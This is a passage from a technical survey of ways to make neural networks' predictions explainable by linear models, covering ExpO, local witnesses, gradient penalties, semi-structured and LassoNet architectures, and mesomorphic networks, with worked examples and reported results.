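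If α is too large, the loss on the labels rises even on the training data, and the network's predictions on new data become no more accurate than the linear model's, which leaves little reason to keep the network. Dialameh and colleagues warn that too large a weight in DL-Reg makes the network behave entirely like a linear regression. Another check is calibration among patients for whom the network predicts a much higher risk than the auxiliary model does. If their actual death rate is consistently higher than the network predicts, the penalty is probably holding the predictions down.

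### Why a penalised network is still not a linear model

For any finite α, the ideal network keeps part of the nonlinear remainder. The myeloma networks also kept using features that the auxiliary model lacked. Even at α = 8, a measure of kappa free light chains ranked third in importance, although its coefficient in the auxiliary model was effectively zero. In the thesis, the two models gave different yes-or-no predictions for about one patient in ten. The auxiliary model's coefficients therefore do not exactly explain the network, and an analyst still needs to fit a surrogate to the trained network and measure its fidelity.

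Similar predictions don't guarantee similar slopes. Suppose the linear model is g(x) and the network computes g(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, so a penalty on predictions would be tiny, but their slopes can differ by as much as 10. Controlling how a network responds to small changes in its input requires a penalty that applies around each input.

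## Training a network to be close to linear around each input

A network can be nearly linear around every input and still be strongly curved overall. For example, if a network computes f(x) = x² and its inputs are standard normal, the best single line is flat and leaves all of f's variance, which is 2, unexplained. DL-Reg measures the distance from this line, so it would push the network towards a constant. But if the inputs are instead drawn from a normal distribution with mean x* and standard deviation σ, the best line has slope 2x* and leaves a variance of only 2σ⁴ unexplained, or 0.0002 when σ is 0.1. A local surrogate can therefore describe the network accurately around both x* = 1 and x* = −1, with a slope of 2 at the first and −2 at the second.

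A training penalty on these local errors makes single predictions easier to explain and still allows a feature's effect to differ between inputs. The penalty has to tolerate some error because, as Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, a function that is exactly linear in every neighbourhood is linear everywhere. The neighbourhoods overlap, so they would all have to share the same linear function.

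### How ExpO computes its penalty

ExpO, short for explanation-based optimisation, is the best-known penalty of this kind for tables of numbers. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, compute it for each training input x in four steps:

1. Sample m points from a normal distribution of width σ centred on x.
2. Run the network on each point.
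3. Fit a linear model to the m outputs by least squares.
4. Average the squared differences between the network's outputs and the linear model's.

Training then minimises the usual loss plus α times the average penalty.

Suppose f(x) = x² and the three sampled points are −1, 0 and 1. The outputs are 1, 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is flat at 2/3, and the errors are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. The penalty is the average squared error, about 0.22.

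Reducing the penalty during training requires its derivative with respect to the network's weights. The linear model changes whenever the outputs change, but this change can be ignored when calculating the derivative. The least-squares coefficients already minimise the squared error, so a tiny change in them has no first-order effect on it. The derivative with respect to each output is therefore 2/m times the error at that point, here 0.22, −0.44 and 0.22. A training step lowers the outputs at −1 and 1 and raises the output at 0, which flattens the bend. The next step samples new points and fits a new line.

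### Cost and the one-dimensional version

With d features, setting up the least-squares equations takes about d²m operations, and solving them takes about d³. The total is therefore O(d³ + d²m) operations, plus m runs of the network, for every training example at every step.

The number of samples, m, has to grow with the number of features, d, because a linear model can match every output exactly when there are too few points, as with DL-Reg's small batches. With an intercept, the penalty is always zero unless m is at least d + 2. Plumb and colleagues state that m must be at least d, but this is slightly too low even for their formula, which has no intercept. m should be much larger than the minimum. With 102 features, the most in their experiments, a linear model fitted to 206 points would still absorb about half of the nonlinear part by chance. Because m grows with d, doubling the number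 of features makes the fit take about eight times as much computation.

A variant called ExpO-1D needs less computation. It picks one feature at random, changes only that feature and fits a line along it. The computation grows only with m, and on a dataset with 90 features each training step took half as long. However, ExpO-1D can miss interactions between features. For example, the function 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its one-dimensional penalty is zero everywhere, even though its full penalty is σ⁴, or 0.0625 when σ = 0.5.

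### Fidelity and accuracy

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on six small regression datasets (the paper's text mentions seven) and on MSD, a set of about 515,000 songs whose release years the network predicts. They trained with σ = 0.5, then explained test predictions with LIME and measured the surrogate's error at points sampled with σ = 0.1. The table leaves out one small dataset that was almost perfectly linear. All errors are mean squared errors, with the target scaled to a variance of 1.

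| Dataset | Features | Network's error on the labels: normal | With ExpO | Surrogate's error: normal | With ExpO | With ExpO-1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 7 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Communities | 102 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| House prices | 11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Music | 69 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| Red wine quality | 11 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
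| Songs (MSD) | 90 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.058 |

ExpO reduced the surrogate's error by 28% to 92% on these datasets. Plumb and colleagues report gains of at least about 25%, and often above 50%, on all their fidelity and stability measures. On SUPPORT2, a dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, ExpO cut the surrogate's error from 0.182 to 0.051, while accuracy went from 83.0% to 83.4%. ExpO-1D cut the error to 0.085 and lowered accuracy to 82.0%.

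ExpO slightly improved the network's predictions on several datasets, but ordinary penalties on the size of the weights reduced the prediction error about as much on the communities and music data. Those penalties had almost no effect on the surrogate's error, so the gain in fidelity does come from ExpO.

The fidelity figures depend more on the surrogate's value at x than on its slopes. If the surrogate is off by e at x and one of its slopes is off by δ, its average squared error is about e² + σ²δ². At σ = 0.1, a slope error of 0.3 adds only 0.0009. On every dataset, the error at x was nearly the same as the average over the neighbourhood (both were 0.140 on house prices, for example). Most of the improvement therefore came from the surrogate passing closer to the network's prediction at x. Koriche and colleagues' anchored surrogates achieve this without retraining the network.

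### The user study

A user study gives more direct evidence about the coefficients. Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to raise a network's predicted house price by a set amount. Participants changed one feature at a time by a fixed step and saw a new explanation after each change. They worked with two networks side by side, one trained normally and one with ExpO, starting from the same house. The interface showed only the size of each feature's expected effect and hid the features' names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about houses.

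Each participant completed five rounds. After removing six people who had taken an extreme number of steps in some round, probably by clicking at random, Plumb and colleagues found:

| | Normal network | ExpO network | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach the target | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| Participants who found its explanations more useful | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Participants who found it closer to their expectations | 11 | 26 | 17 |

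The difference in steps is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but better explanations may not be the only cause. The two networks are different functions, and one may respond more strongly to its most important feature. In five other housing examples from the paper, the largest coefficient averages 0.46 with ExpO and 0.33 without. Someone who always changed the strongest feature would then need about 30% fewer steps with ExpO, which matches the difference in the study. A simple program that chose features from the explanations also finished faster with ExpO, but it used the same two networks, so its result can't separate the two possible causes. The answers about expectations are better evidence that the explanations themselves improved. Most participants who preferred the normal network said it let them reach the target more quickly or easily. Plumb and colleagues suspect its predicted price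 sometimes jumped into the target range by luck.

### Choosing the width

The housing experiment involved three widths. ExpO trained the network at 0.5, and the test used 0.1. LIME's default, which Shrestha and colleagues give as 0.75√d, is about 2.5 for 11 features. For 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2, the full penalty of σ⁴ is 0.0001 at a width of 0.1 but 39 at a width of 2.5, so the same network can be almost linear at one width and far from linear at another.

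If the neighbourhood width is too small, every smooth network already looks linear within it and the penalty does nothing, while too large a width makes the penalty global. Plumb and colleagues found that training with a width of 0.5 generally worked best on the housing data, even when they measured fidelity at 0.1. A width of 0.5 is large, because with independent, standardised features a sampled point lies about 35% as far from x as a typical other example does.

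The shape of the neighbourhood also matters, because ExpO changes each feature independently. It can therefore make the network linear at combinations of feature values that never occur, while leaving it nonlinear between real examples. To test whether the gains carried over to a different kind of neighbourhood, Plumb and colleagues also explained their networks with MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data. ExpO still reduced the surrogate's error on all six small datasets, but by only about 22% on the communities and music data.

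In the workshop version of the paper, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) say that the training neighbourhood should match both the one used for evaluation and the one inside the explanation method, but they don't resolve the conflict between those two. They also prove a bound on how much worse fidelity can be on new inputs than on the training inputs. The bound assumes the same kind of neighbourhood for both sets of inputs, so it doesn't cover a different width or shape. It makes sense to train at the width the explanations will use and to measure fidelity at a few others.

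### Local witnesses for time series

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling*, developed a similar penalty for networks that predict sequences. They describe training as a co-operative game between the network and a set of simple models, which the 2019 paper calls witnesses. Each witness gi is a linear model fitted to the network's outputs in a neighbourhood of one example xi. For a time series, the neighbourhood is the time points just before and after xi, so the method needs no artificial inputs.

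There are two main versions of the penalty:

- symmetric: the average of (f(xj) − gi(xj))² over all points xj in the neighbourhood;
- asymmetric: (f(xi) − gi(xi))², the difference at the central point only.

The symmetric penalty is essentially the one ExpO uses. In the example with outputs 1, 0 and 1, it pulls all three outputs towards the line, while the asymmetric penalty pulls only the middle one. Because neighbourhoods overlap, the symmetric penalty can pull the same output in several directions.

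With squared errors and a fully flexible network, the 2019 paper shows that the asymmetric version leads to

f(xi) = (yi + α gi(xi))/(1 + α)

This is the same mixture of label and linear prediction that an auxiliary-model penalty produces, except that each example has its own linear model. If the neighbourhoods are equally large, the symmetric version replaces gi(xi) with the average prediction of all the witnesses whose neighbourhoods contain xi.

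In one experiment, a network used 80 vibration measurements from machine bearings to predict the next 20. The witnesses were linear models of the two previous time points. The table gives root mean squared errors, multiplied by 100.

| α | Prediction error, asymmetric | Gap between network and witness, asymmetric | Prediction error, symmetric | Gap, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.14 | 4.20 | 8.14 | 4.20 |
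| 0.1 | 8.06 | 4.18 | 8.09 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 8.31 | 3.43 | 8.32 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 9.28 | 1.13 | 9.31 | 1.12 |

The two versions performed almost identically, but the asymmetric one trained faster, at 20.6 sequences per second against 14.6. At α = 10, the gap between network and witness fell by 73%, but the network lost about two thirds of its advantage over a purely linear model, which had an error of 9.83. This is a less favourable trade-off than ExpO's. The gap may also look smaller than it is, because each witness had nine coefficients per measurement channel and at most 19 points to fit.

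The 2019 paper also tested a hard limit on the gap in every neighbourhood. On predicting the toxicity of molecules, with small decision trees as witnesses, the limit lowered the network's AUC from 0.815 to 0.744, while the symmetric penalty raised it from 0.815 to 0.826.

### The neural Lasso

Another approach penalises the network's gradient at each input, which requires no sampling or fitting. *The Neural LASSO* (Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries as the penalty. Like the ordinary Lasso, this pushes small entries towards zero, but the network can depend on a different small set of features around each input.

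The synthetic data had six regions, and in each region the label depended on the product of a different pair of features. A feature counted as relevant to a prediction if its gradient was at least a tenth of the largest one.

| Dataset | AUC: logistic regression | Normal network | Neural Lasso | Relevant features: normal network | Neural Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.498 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 8 | 2 |
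| Income above $50,000 | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 35 | 9 |
| Deaths from sepsis | 0.809 | 0.708 | 0.827 | 35 | 20 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 4,167 | 35 |

The method suited the synthetic data perfectly and found the right number of features. It did badly on the newsgroup posts, probably because many different words indicate a post's topic. On sepsis, most of the improvement seems to come from less overfitting, since an ordinary weight penalty reached 0.816.

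In yes-or-no problems, the penalty acts on the gradient of the sum of the log-probabilities, ln p + ln(1 − p). This gradient equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the log-odds. The penalty is therefore zero at p = 0.5, however strongly a feature affects the log-odds there, and a network can reduce it by making less confident predictions. This may be why Ross and colleagues found that their penalised networks were less certain.

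A short explanation may also be inaccurate away from the input. The gradient of x + 0.01 sin(1000x) varies between −9 and 11, while a line fitted at a width of 0.5 has a slope of almost exactly 1. Penalising gradients also requires differentiating twice, which takes more memory and computation. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) chose a neighbourhood penalty for both reasons when training a network that produces its own coefficients.

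### Features an expert marks as irrelevant

A gradient penalty can also discourage a network from using particular features. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published the year before. An expert marks the features that should not matter for each example, and training penalises the squared gradient with respect to those features only.

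They tested it on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A normal network classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

Choosing α is harder than usual because validation images normally contain the same misleading clue, so a network that uses it scores well on them. Ross recommends increasing α until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equally large, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

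Plumb and colleagues distinguish ExpO, which improves the quality of an explanation (how accurately it describes the network), from Ross's penalty, which changes its content (which features it contains). Suppose an expert marks x2 as irrelevant. Ross's method penalises the function 3x2 heavily, but ExpO does not penalise it because it is linear. ExpO does penalise x1², which Ross's method ignores because it does not depend on x2. If a lender's network relied on postcode, ExpO could make that easier to see but would not discourage it.

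ExpO can change the content of a network's explanations as a side effect. On the housing data, the network trained with ExpO generally relied more than the original network on the share of lower-status residents and less on distance to employment centres. Its explanations therefore describe a different network rather than describing the original one more accurately.

### Retests since 2025

In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025) trained networks and surrogates together. They report fidelity improvements of more than 99% while losing less than 3 percentage points of accuracy. This is the closest recent result to ExpO's, but they worked mainly with global surrogates. The main evidence for ExpO's user study findings, the local witnesses and the neural Lasso still comes from the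 original papers.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) tested Ross's penalty more directly in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. When they repeated the experiment with grey squares, the penalty raised average accuracy from 64% to 92%, and accuracy in the worst-performing group of images from 22% to 85%. On real photographs of skin lesions, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 52% to 63% but lowered the average from 82% to 73%.

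They argue that a gradient at a single point is an unreliable target, because it can be small there and large nearby. For instance, the gradient of x2² is zero at x2 = 0, but the function changes as soon as x2 moves. They altered the marked features at random and penalised the largest gradient they found. On the skin lesions, this raised the average to 87% and the worst group to 78%.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel reported smaller benefits in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026). They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading clues, such as a coloured patch that matched the type of clothing in 50% to 95% of training images. Penalties on gradients outside the clothing, and similar penalties matching the gradients to its outline, increased the share of importance assigned to the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But on test images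 where the clues were random, the penalties raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, even though the researchers chose the penalty weights that did best on those images. The averages include settings with weak clues or none, where there was little to correct.

Training on extra images that showed only the clothing worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. The gradient penalties improved gradient-based explanations more than LIME or SHAP explanations, and they did not reliably increase fidelity. A network's gradients can therefore shift toward the right features while its predictions still depend partly on the wrong ones.

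## Building a linear part into the network

The methods described so far take their coefficients from a separate linear model, even when a training penalty such as ExpO's makes that model more accurate. Other architectures use the coefficients in the formula that produces the prediction. One design adds a linear term to an ordinary network, and another has the network compute new coefficients for every input. In both designs, many different sets of coefficients give exactly the same predictions, so the coefficients mean little without further constraints, even though reading them seems to require no approximation.

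### Why an added linear term has no definite coefficient

A semi-structured network computes

f(x) = β0 + Σ βjxj + d(x)

where d is an ordinary network that may receive the same features. The coefficients are supposed to capture the linear effects and d the curves and interactions. However, as Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, point out, d can represent linear functions too. If the true relationship is y = 2x, the linear term can supply cx and the network (2 − c)x for any number c. The predictions and the loss are the same each time, so no amount of data can determine c. Statisticians say that such a coefficient is not identified.

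Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021) show the problem in a small simulation in their paper on *deepregression*, a software package for these models. They generated 1,000 examples of y = 2x plus noise and gave x to both the linear term and the network.

| Model | Coefficient of x |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 2.010 |
| Linear term plus network | 0.907 |
| Linear term plus network, with projection | 2.002 |

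In the second row, the network must have supplied the remaining slope of about 1.1. A reader who took the coefficient as the whole effect would underestimate the effect by more than half. The value 0.907 is also not meaningful in itself, since training from a different starting point could have split the slope differently.

The network sometimes takes over almost the whole linear effect. In *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks*, Rügamer, Liew and colleagues (2024) used motion-sensor signals to predict the forces that turn a person's joints. The linear part showed no effect for a sensor on the shin until they corrected the coefficients, after which clear patterns appeared. But in a model of flight delays, the same kind of correction changed most effects only slightly.

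### Projecting out the linear part

The remedy is to remove from the network's part everything that a linear model could reproduce. If a hidden unit outputs 0, 0 and 2 when x is −1, 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is 2/3 + x. Subtracting this line leaves 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, which have no linear trend in x, so only the linear term can represent such a trend.

For several features, let X be the matrix of inputs, with one row per example and a column of ones for the intercept. The matrix

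P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

turns any list of outputs into its best linear fit, and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, leaves the remainder. The deepregression software multiplies the outputs of the network's last hidden layer by I − P. The network's contribution is a weighted sum of those outputs, so it has no linear trend either. It can still contain curves and interactions.

This determines the coefficients, and it also shows what they are. If r is the network's projected contribution, then f = Xβ + r and Xᵀr = 0, so

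(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf = β

The left-hand side is the formula for a global surrogate fitted to the whole model by least squares. The built-in coefficients therefore equal those an analyst would get by fitting a linear surrogate to the finished network on the same inputs, and they have the same weaknesses, including dependence on the inputs.

When training minimises squared error and converges fully, the errors have no linear trend, so the coefficients also match those of the linear model trained on the labels. The small difference between 2.002 and 2.010 in the simulation is probably because training stopped early or held out some of the data.

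### Projecting during training or afterwards

Projection during training usually removes the network's whole contribution if a batch has no more examples than X has columns, for the same reason that DL-Reg's penalty vanishes on small batches. If the projection stays on after training, predictions also depend on which other examples are in the batch. A lender that scored one applicant at a time would get a purely linear prediction for each, whatever the network had learned. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) shows that this prediction error shrinks in proportion to one over the batch size, and that switching off the projection after training avoids it.

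Rügamer's preferred solution is to train the network without any projection and then move the linear part across:

- new β = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀd
- new network part = d − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀd

This step adds to one part what it subtracts from the other, so predictions on those inputs stay the same. In the simulation above, it would add the network's slope of about 1.1 to the coefficient of 0.907. The calculation needs only running totals of XᵀX and Xᵀd, so it works on datasets too large to process at once.

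The table compares the two approaches on six standard datasets. The linear part here was an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve instead of a straight line. The figures are mean squared errors. For models that include a network, they are from the better of two network sizes.

| Dataset | Additive model alone | Network alone | Projected during training | Projected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
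| Airfoil noise | 119 | 22 | 113 | 6 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 58 | 120 | 57 |
| Energy use | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yachts | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Projection during training left the combined model barely better than the additive model alone, so the network contributed almost nothing. This is a failure of training, because Rügamer proves that when there are more examples than columns, the projection doesn't reduce the range of functions the model can represent.

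The last column shows that a network with an additive part can be as accurate as an ordinary network, and much more accurate on the airfoil data. The projection itself can't account for any gain, because it leaves predictions unchanged. Accuracy is a better reason to build in an additive part than the coefficients are, since an analyst can get those from any network.

### How much of the model the coefficients describe

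In *findr*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) use a projected network to predict loan defaults. They argue that identified coefficients are necessary but not sufficient for interpretation, because the network's part may still drive most scores or decisions. They therefore measure how much of the variation in the log-odds comes from the linear part, how often it gives the same decision as the full model, and whether its coefficients have the same direction as the model's local effects.

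The running example illustrates these checks. Suppose the log-odds of default are 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2, the inputs are independent standard normals, and the lender refuses anyone with log-odds above zero. The linear part, 1 + x1 + x2, accounts for 67% of the variance in the log-odds and agrees with the full model's decision for about 82% of applicants. For the rest, nearly one in five, the explanation would imply the opposite decision, even though the coefficients are perfectly identified. The coefficient of x1 has the right sign for 84% of applicants.

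On simulated data and eight public credit datasets, Medina-Olivares and colleagues found that their model behaved much like logistic regression when the relationship was nearly linear. When it was not, the model recovered much of the accuracy that an ordinary neural network gains over logistic regression. In those cases, however, the coefficients describe less of the model.

### LassoNet's constraint

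Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, use the linear term to decide which features the network may use at all. LassoNet also adds a linear term to a network, and its training minimises

loss + α Σ |βj|, subject to |Wjk| ≤ M|βj|

where Wjk is the weight from feature j to unit k in the first hidden layer. The penalty pushes some linear coefficients to zero, and the constraint then forces all of those features' first-layer weights to zero too.

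M sets how much nonlinearity each feature can have relative to its linear coefficient. If M = 0, every first-layer weight is zero, leaving only the linear term, and the method becomes the ordinary Lasso. As M approaches infinity, even a tiny βj allows first-layer weights of any size, so the penalty has almost no effect and the result is an ordinary unpenalised network.

In LassoNet, a feature with a coefficient of zero has no route into the network, so changing it can never change the output. A zero coefficient in a global surrogate doesn't guarantee this, as Eshbaugh's x · sin(x) example showed. But a zero in LassoNet doesn't mean that the feature is unrelated to the outcome, because the method may have dropped it and kept a nearly identical one instead.

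The size and sign of a nonzero coefficient are much less informative, since LassoNet has no projection. Suppose the model computes f = 3x and M is 10. With β = 0.1, the first-layer weights can be as large as 1, which is enough to build

2.9 · ReLU(x) − 2.9 · ReLU(−x) = 2.9x

With β = 0.1, the linear term supplies 0.1x and the network supplies the other 2.9x. With β = −0.1, the network can supply 3.1x instead. The penalty and the predictions are the same in both cases, but the negative coefficient has the wrong sign. An analyst could correct this after training by projecting the network's part onto the selected features and moving the linear trend into β.

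The size of the penalty is also less meaningful than it looks, because the constraint applies only to the first layer. In principle, for any M above zero, a network could bring the penalty close to zero without dropping any feature by shrinking every βj and first-layer weight and enlarging the later weights to compensate. LassoNet does drop features in practice, probably because gradient training changes the later weights only gradually. The result therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the formula. Lemhadri and colleagues found that models generalised better when training started with all the features and removed them one by one than when it started with few and added more.

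The selection was tested on Boston house prices by adding 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real features. The test error was lowest with 13 features selected. Twelve of these were real, which is a good result, but one noise column also got a nonzero coefficient.

Feature selections can also change when the data contain noise or misleading correlations. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains LassoNet partly on inputs altered in the direction that most increases the loss. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, this made the selected features 6.3% more reproducible. The paper also reports a 5.3% gain in accuracy on a lung cancer dataset of 87 samples, but only about 17 were used for testing, so the gain amounts to roughly one more patient classified correctly.

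### Coefficients that change with the input

The other architecture has no fixed coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, write the prediction as

f(x) = Σ θj(x) hj(x)

where a network computes the coefficients θj(x) for each input. The hj(x) can be the original features or concepts that the model learns, such as diagonal strokes in images of digits. If a lender used this model, an applicant would receive one coefficient per feature, and the contributions would add up exactly to the prediction.

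Exact addition doesn't make θj(x) the effect of changing feature j. If the features are the original ones, the product rule gives

∂f/∂xk = θk(x) + Σ xj ∂θj/∂xk

The second term appears because changing a feature also changes the coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that without further constraints the model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network. They therefore penalise the distance between the gradient and the coefficients, ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖, which is small when the second term is small.

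The effect of this penalty depends on whether the intercept is fixed or can vary. With a fixed intercept of 1, the coefficients of f = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 could be (1 + x2, 1) or (1, 1 + x1). But they can't equal the gradient, (1 + x2, 1 + x1), because multiplying the gradient by the features counts x1x2 twice. An intercept of 1 − x1x2 corrects the double counting, so a model whose intercept can vary can match both the prediction and the gradient. If the intercept is fixed, the penalty can be zero everywhere only for a function that is linear or has a kink at zero, like |x|. A large penalty then pushes the whole network towards a single linear model, which defeats the purpose of letting the coefficients vary.

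On MNIST digits, accuracy fell only from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% at the penalty's highest weight. Another model predicted the risk scores that a company's secret algorithm, COMPAS, had given to criminal defendants. It reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also searched for small changes in the input that altered the explanation as much as possible. Their model's explanations changed much less than those of LIME or SHAP. This stability is useful but not sufficient, because a model that used the same coefficients for every input would also be perfectly stable.

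### Mesomorphic networks

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, apply the same idea directly to the features in a table. For each input, a deep network produces an intercept w0(x) and weights wj(x), and the model predicts

f(x) = w0(x) + Σ wj(x)xj

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The importance of a feature is wj(x)xj. Because the features are standardised, this is the feature's contribution measured from the average. One run of the network gives both the prediction and the explanation, whereas LIME has to sample inputs and fit a surrogate.

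Kadra and colleagues argue that the weights for one input also describe its neighbours. They tested this on two interlocking half-moons of points, which the full model classified perfectly. For each point, they used its linear model to classify the nearest points from each class. Accuracy was 84% for 10 neighbours and 77% for 200. Guessing would score 50%, so the weights contain some local information, but they misclassify about one neighbour in six even close to the point.

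*ECG-IMN* (2026) adapts the method to heart recordings from 12 leads, with 500 or 1,000 measurements per lead. A linear model of such a recording can have thousands of coefficients, but the prediction gives only one equation to determine them.

### Right predictions from wrong coefficients

The function y = x1 + 3x2, which Hammer and colleagues consider, shows how badly this can go wrong. Its true effects are (1, 3), and at the point (2, 4) it equals 14. The weights (7, 0) also give 14, although they attribute the whole prediction to the less important feature. The table lists two more explanations and the output each predicts at the nearby point (3, 5), where the true value is 18.

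| Intercept | Weights | Prediction at (2, 4) | L1 penalty | Prediction at (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| 0 | (7, 0) | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| 0 | (0, 3.5) | 14 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 14 | (0, 0) | 14 | 14 | 14 |

A mesomorphic network can produce any of these explanations at (2, 4) and still predict perfectly everywhere, because it can use different weights at each point.

Hammer and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty encourages such solutions. This is true in general, but not in their example, where (7, 0) has a higher penalty than the true weights and the penalty favours (0, 3.5). The total weight needed for a given prediction is smallest when all of it is on the feature with the largest absolute value, because each unit of weight there changes the prediction most. The penalty also includes the intercept, which acts like a feature that always equals 1.

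The penalty alone would therefore produce explanations that ignore whether a feature affects the outcome. If every feature is within one standard deviation of its mean, all the weight goes to the intercept and no feature appears to matter. Otherwise, all the weight goes to the person's most unusual feature. With two independent standard normal features, the first case covers 47% of inputs. With 20, it covers about one in 2,000, so nearly every explanation would give all the weight to the person's most unusual feature.

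### Local fidelity regularisation

In June 2026, Hammer and colleagues proposed a penalty that requires the weights at one input to predict the network's output at others nearby. For each training input x, they pick a random neighbour from the same class, or one with a similar outcome if the outcome is a number, and create a point x̃ somewhere on the line between the two. After repeating this K times, they compute

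(1/K) Σ (f(x̃k) − w0(x) − Σ wj(x)x̃kj)²

They call this local fidelity regularisation. In the table above, if x̃ is (3, 5), the penalty is 0 for the true weights, 9 for (7, 0), 0.25 for (0, 3.5) and 16 for the explanation with only an intercept. ExpO penalises a similar error but fits a new linear model around each input, whereas this method uses the weights the network has already produced.

They tested it on the running example, 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 plus noise, with 2,000 training examples. Both networks in the table also had an L1 penalty of weight 0.01. The coefficients are for one arbitrary test point, (−0.0951, −0.3330).

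| | True value | Without the new penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x1 | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x2 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Test error of the model (MSE) | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Without the new penalty, the network predicted almost as well as the noise allows, but according to its explanation, neither feature mattered. This is expected from the argument about the L1 penalty, because both features are below 1 in absolute value. The absolute values of the true intercept and effects sum to 2.54, while the network's sum to 0.61.

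The collapse did not occur in every network. TabResNet, a different type of network, gave effects of 0.488 and 0.702 without the new penalty and 0.567 and 0.904 with it. The penalty also reduced its test error from 0.044 to 0.024. These results are for a single point, so they are more useful for illustrating the problem than for estimating how common it is.

The choice of neighbours is a possible weakness. If a neighbour and every point between it and x had exactly the same outcome as x, an explanation with only an intercept would predict them all perfectly and incur no penalty. The good results on the running example suggest that its neighbours' outcomes differed enough to prevent this, but a very strict definition of "similar outcome" could cause the collapse again.

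Hammer and colleagues also used artificial benchmarks that measure how accurately an explanation predicts the effect of small changes in the input. On a function with sudden steps, the error was 3.95 for the original mesomorphic network, 0.13 with the new penalty and 3.20 for LIME. This comparison favours the new method, because the penalty trains the network to reduce almost the same error and LIME was explaining a different network. Most methods' explanations ranked the features about equally well.

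The table shows the average AUC on seven real datasets, including credit risk, blood donation and software defects.

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| TabResNet | 0.787 |
| Mesomorphic network | 0.808 |
| Mesomorphic network with local fidelity regularisation | 0.818 |
| Logistic regression | 0.820 |
| Random forest | 0.828 |
| CatBoost | 0.829 |

The new penalty raised the mesomorphic network's AUC on five datasets and lowered it on two, so making the coefficients more faithful didn't reduce accuracy on average. But logistic regression was just as accurate, and it uses one set of coefficients for everyone. On data like these, there is little reason to use a network that produces a separate set for each person.

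### Fixed coefficients with corrections in NIMO

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, combine fixed coefficients with adjustments for each input. With standardised features, their model is

f(x) = β0 + Σ xjβj(1 + gj(x₋j)), with gj(0) = 0

where x₋j contains every feature except xj. The network g adjusts each coefficient according to the other features, and the adjustment is zero when those features are at their means. This makes βj the effect of feature j when all the others are average. Since gj can't depend on xj, the network can't absorb this effect, and the coefficients are identified without a projection.

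For 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2, NIMO's coefficients are (1, 1), the same as the global surrogate's on standard normal inputs. They differ for f = 1 + x1 + x1x2², where the effect of x1 depends on x2. NIMO gives x1 a coefficient of 1, which is its effect when x2 is at its mean, while the surrogate gives it 2, which is its average effect over standard normal inputs. NIMO's coefficient therefore describes the effect for an average person, who may not exist if some features are yes-or-no variables. For example, if 30% of people are self-employed, the average person has a value of 0.3 for that feature, but every real person has either 0 or 1.

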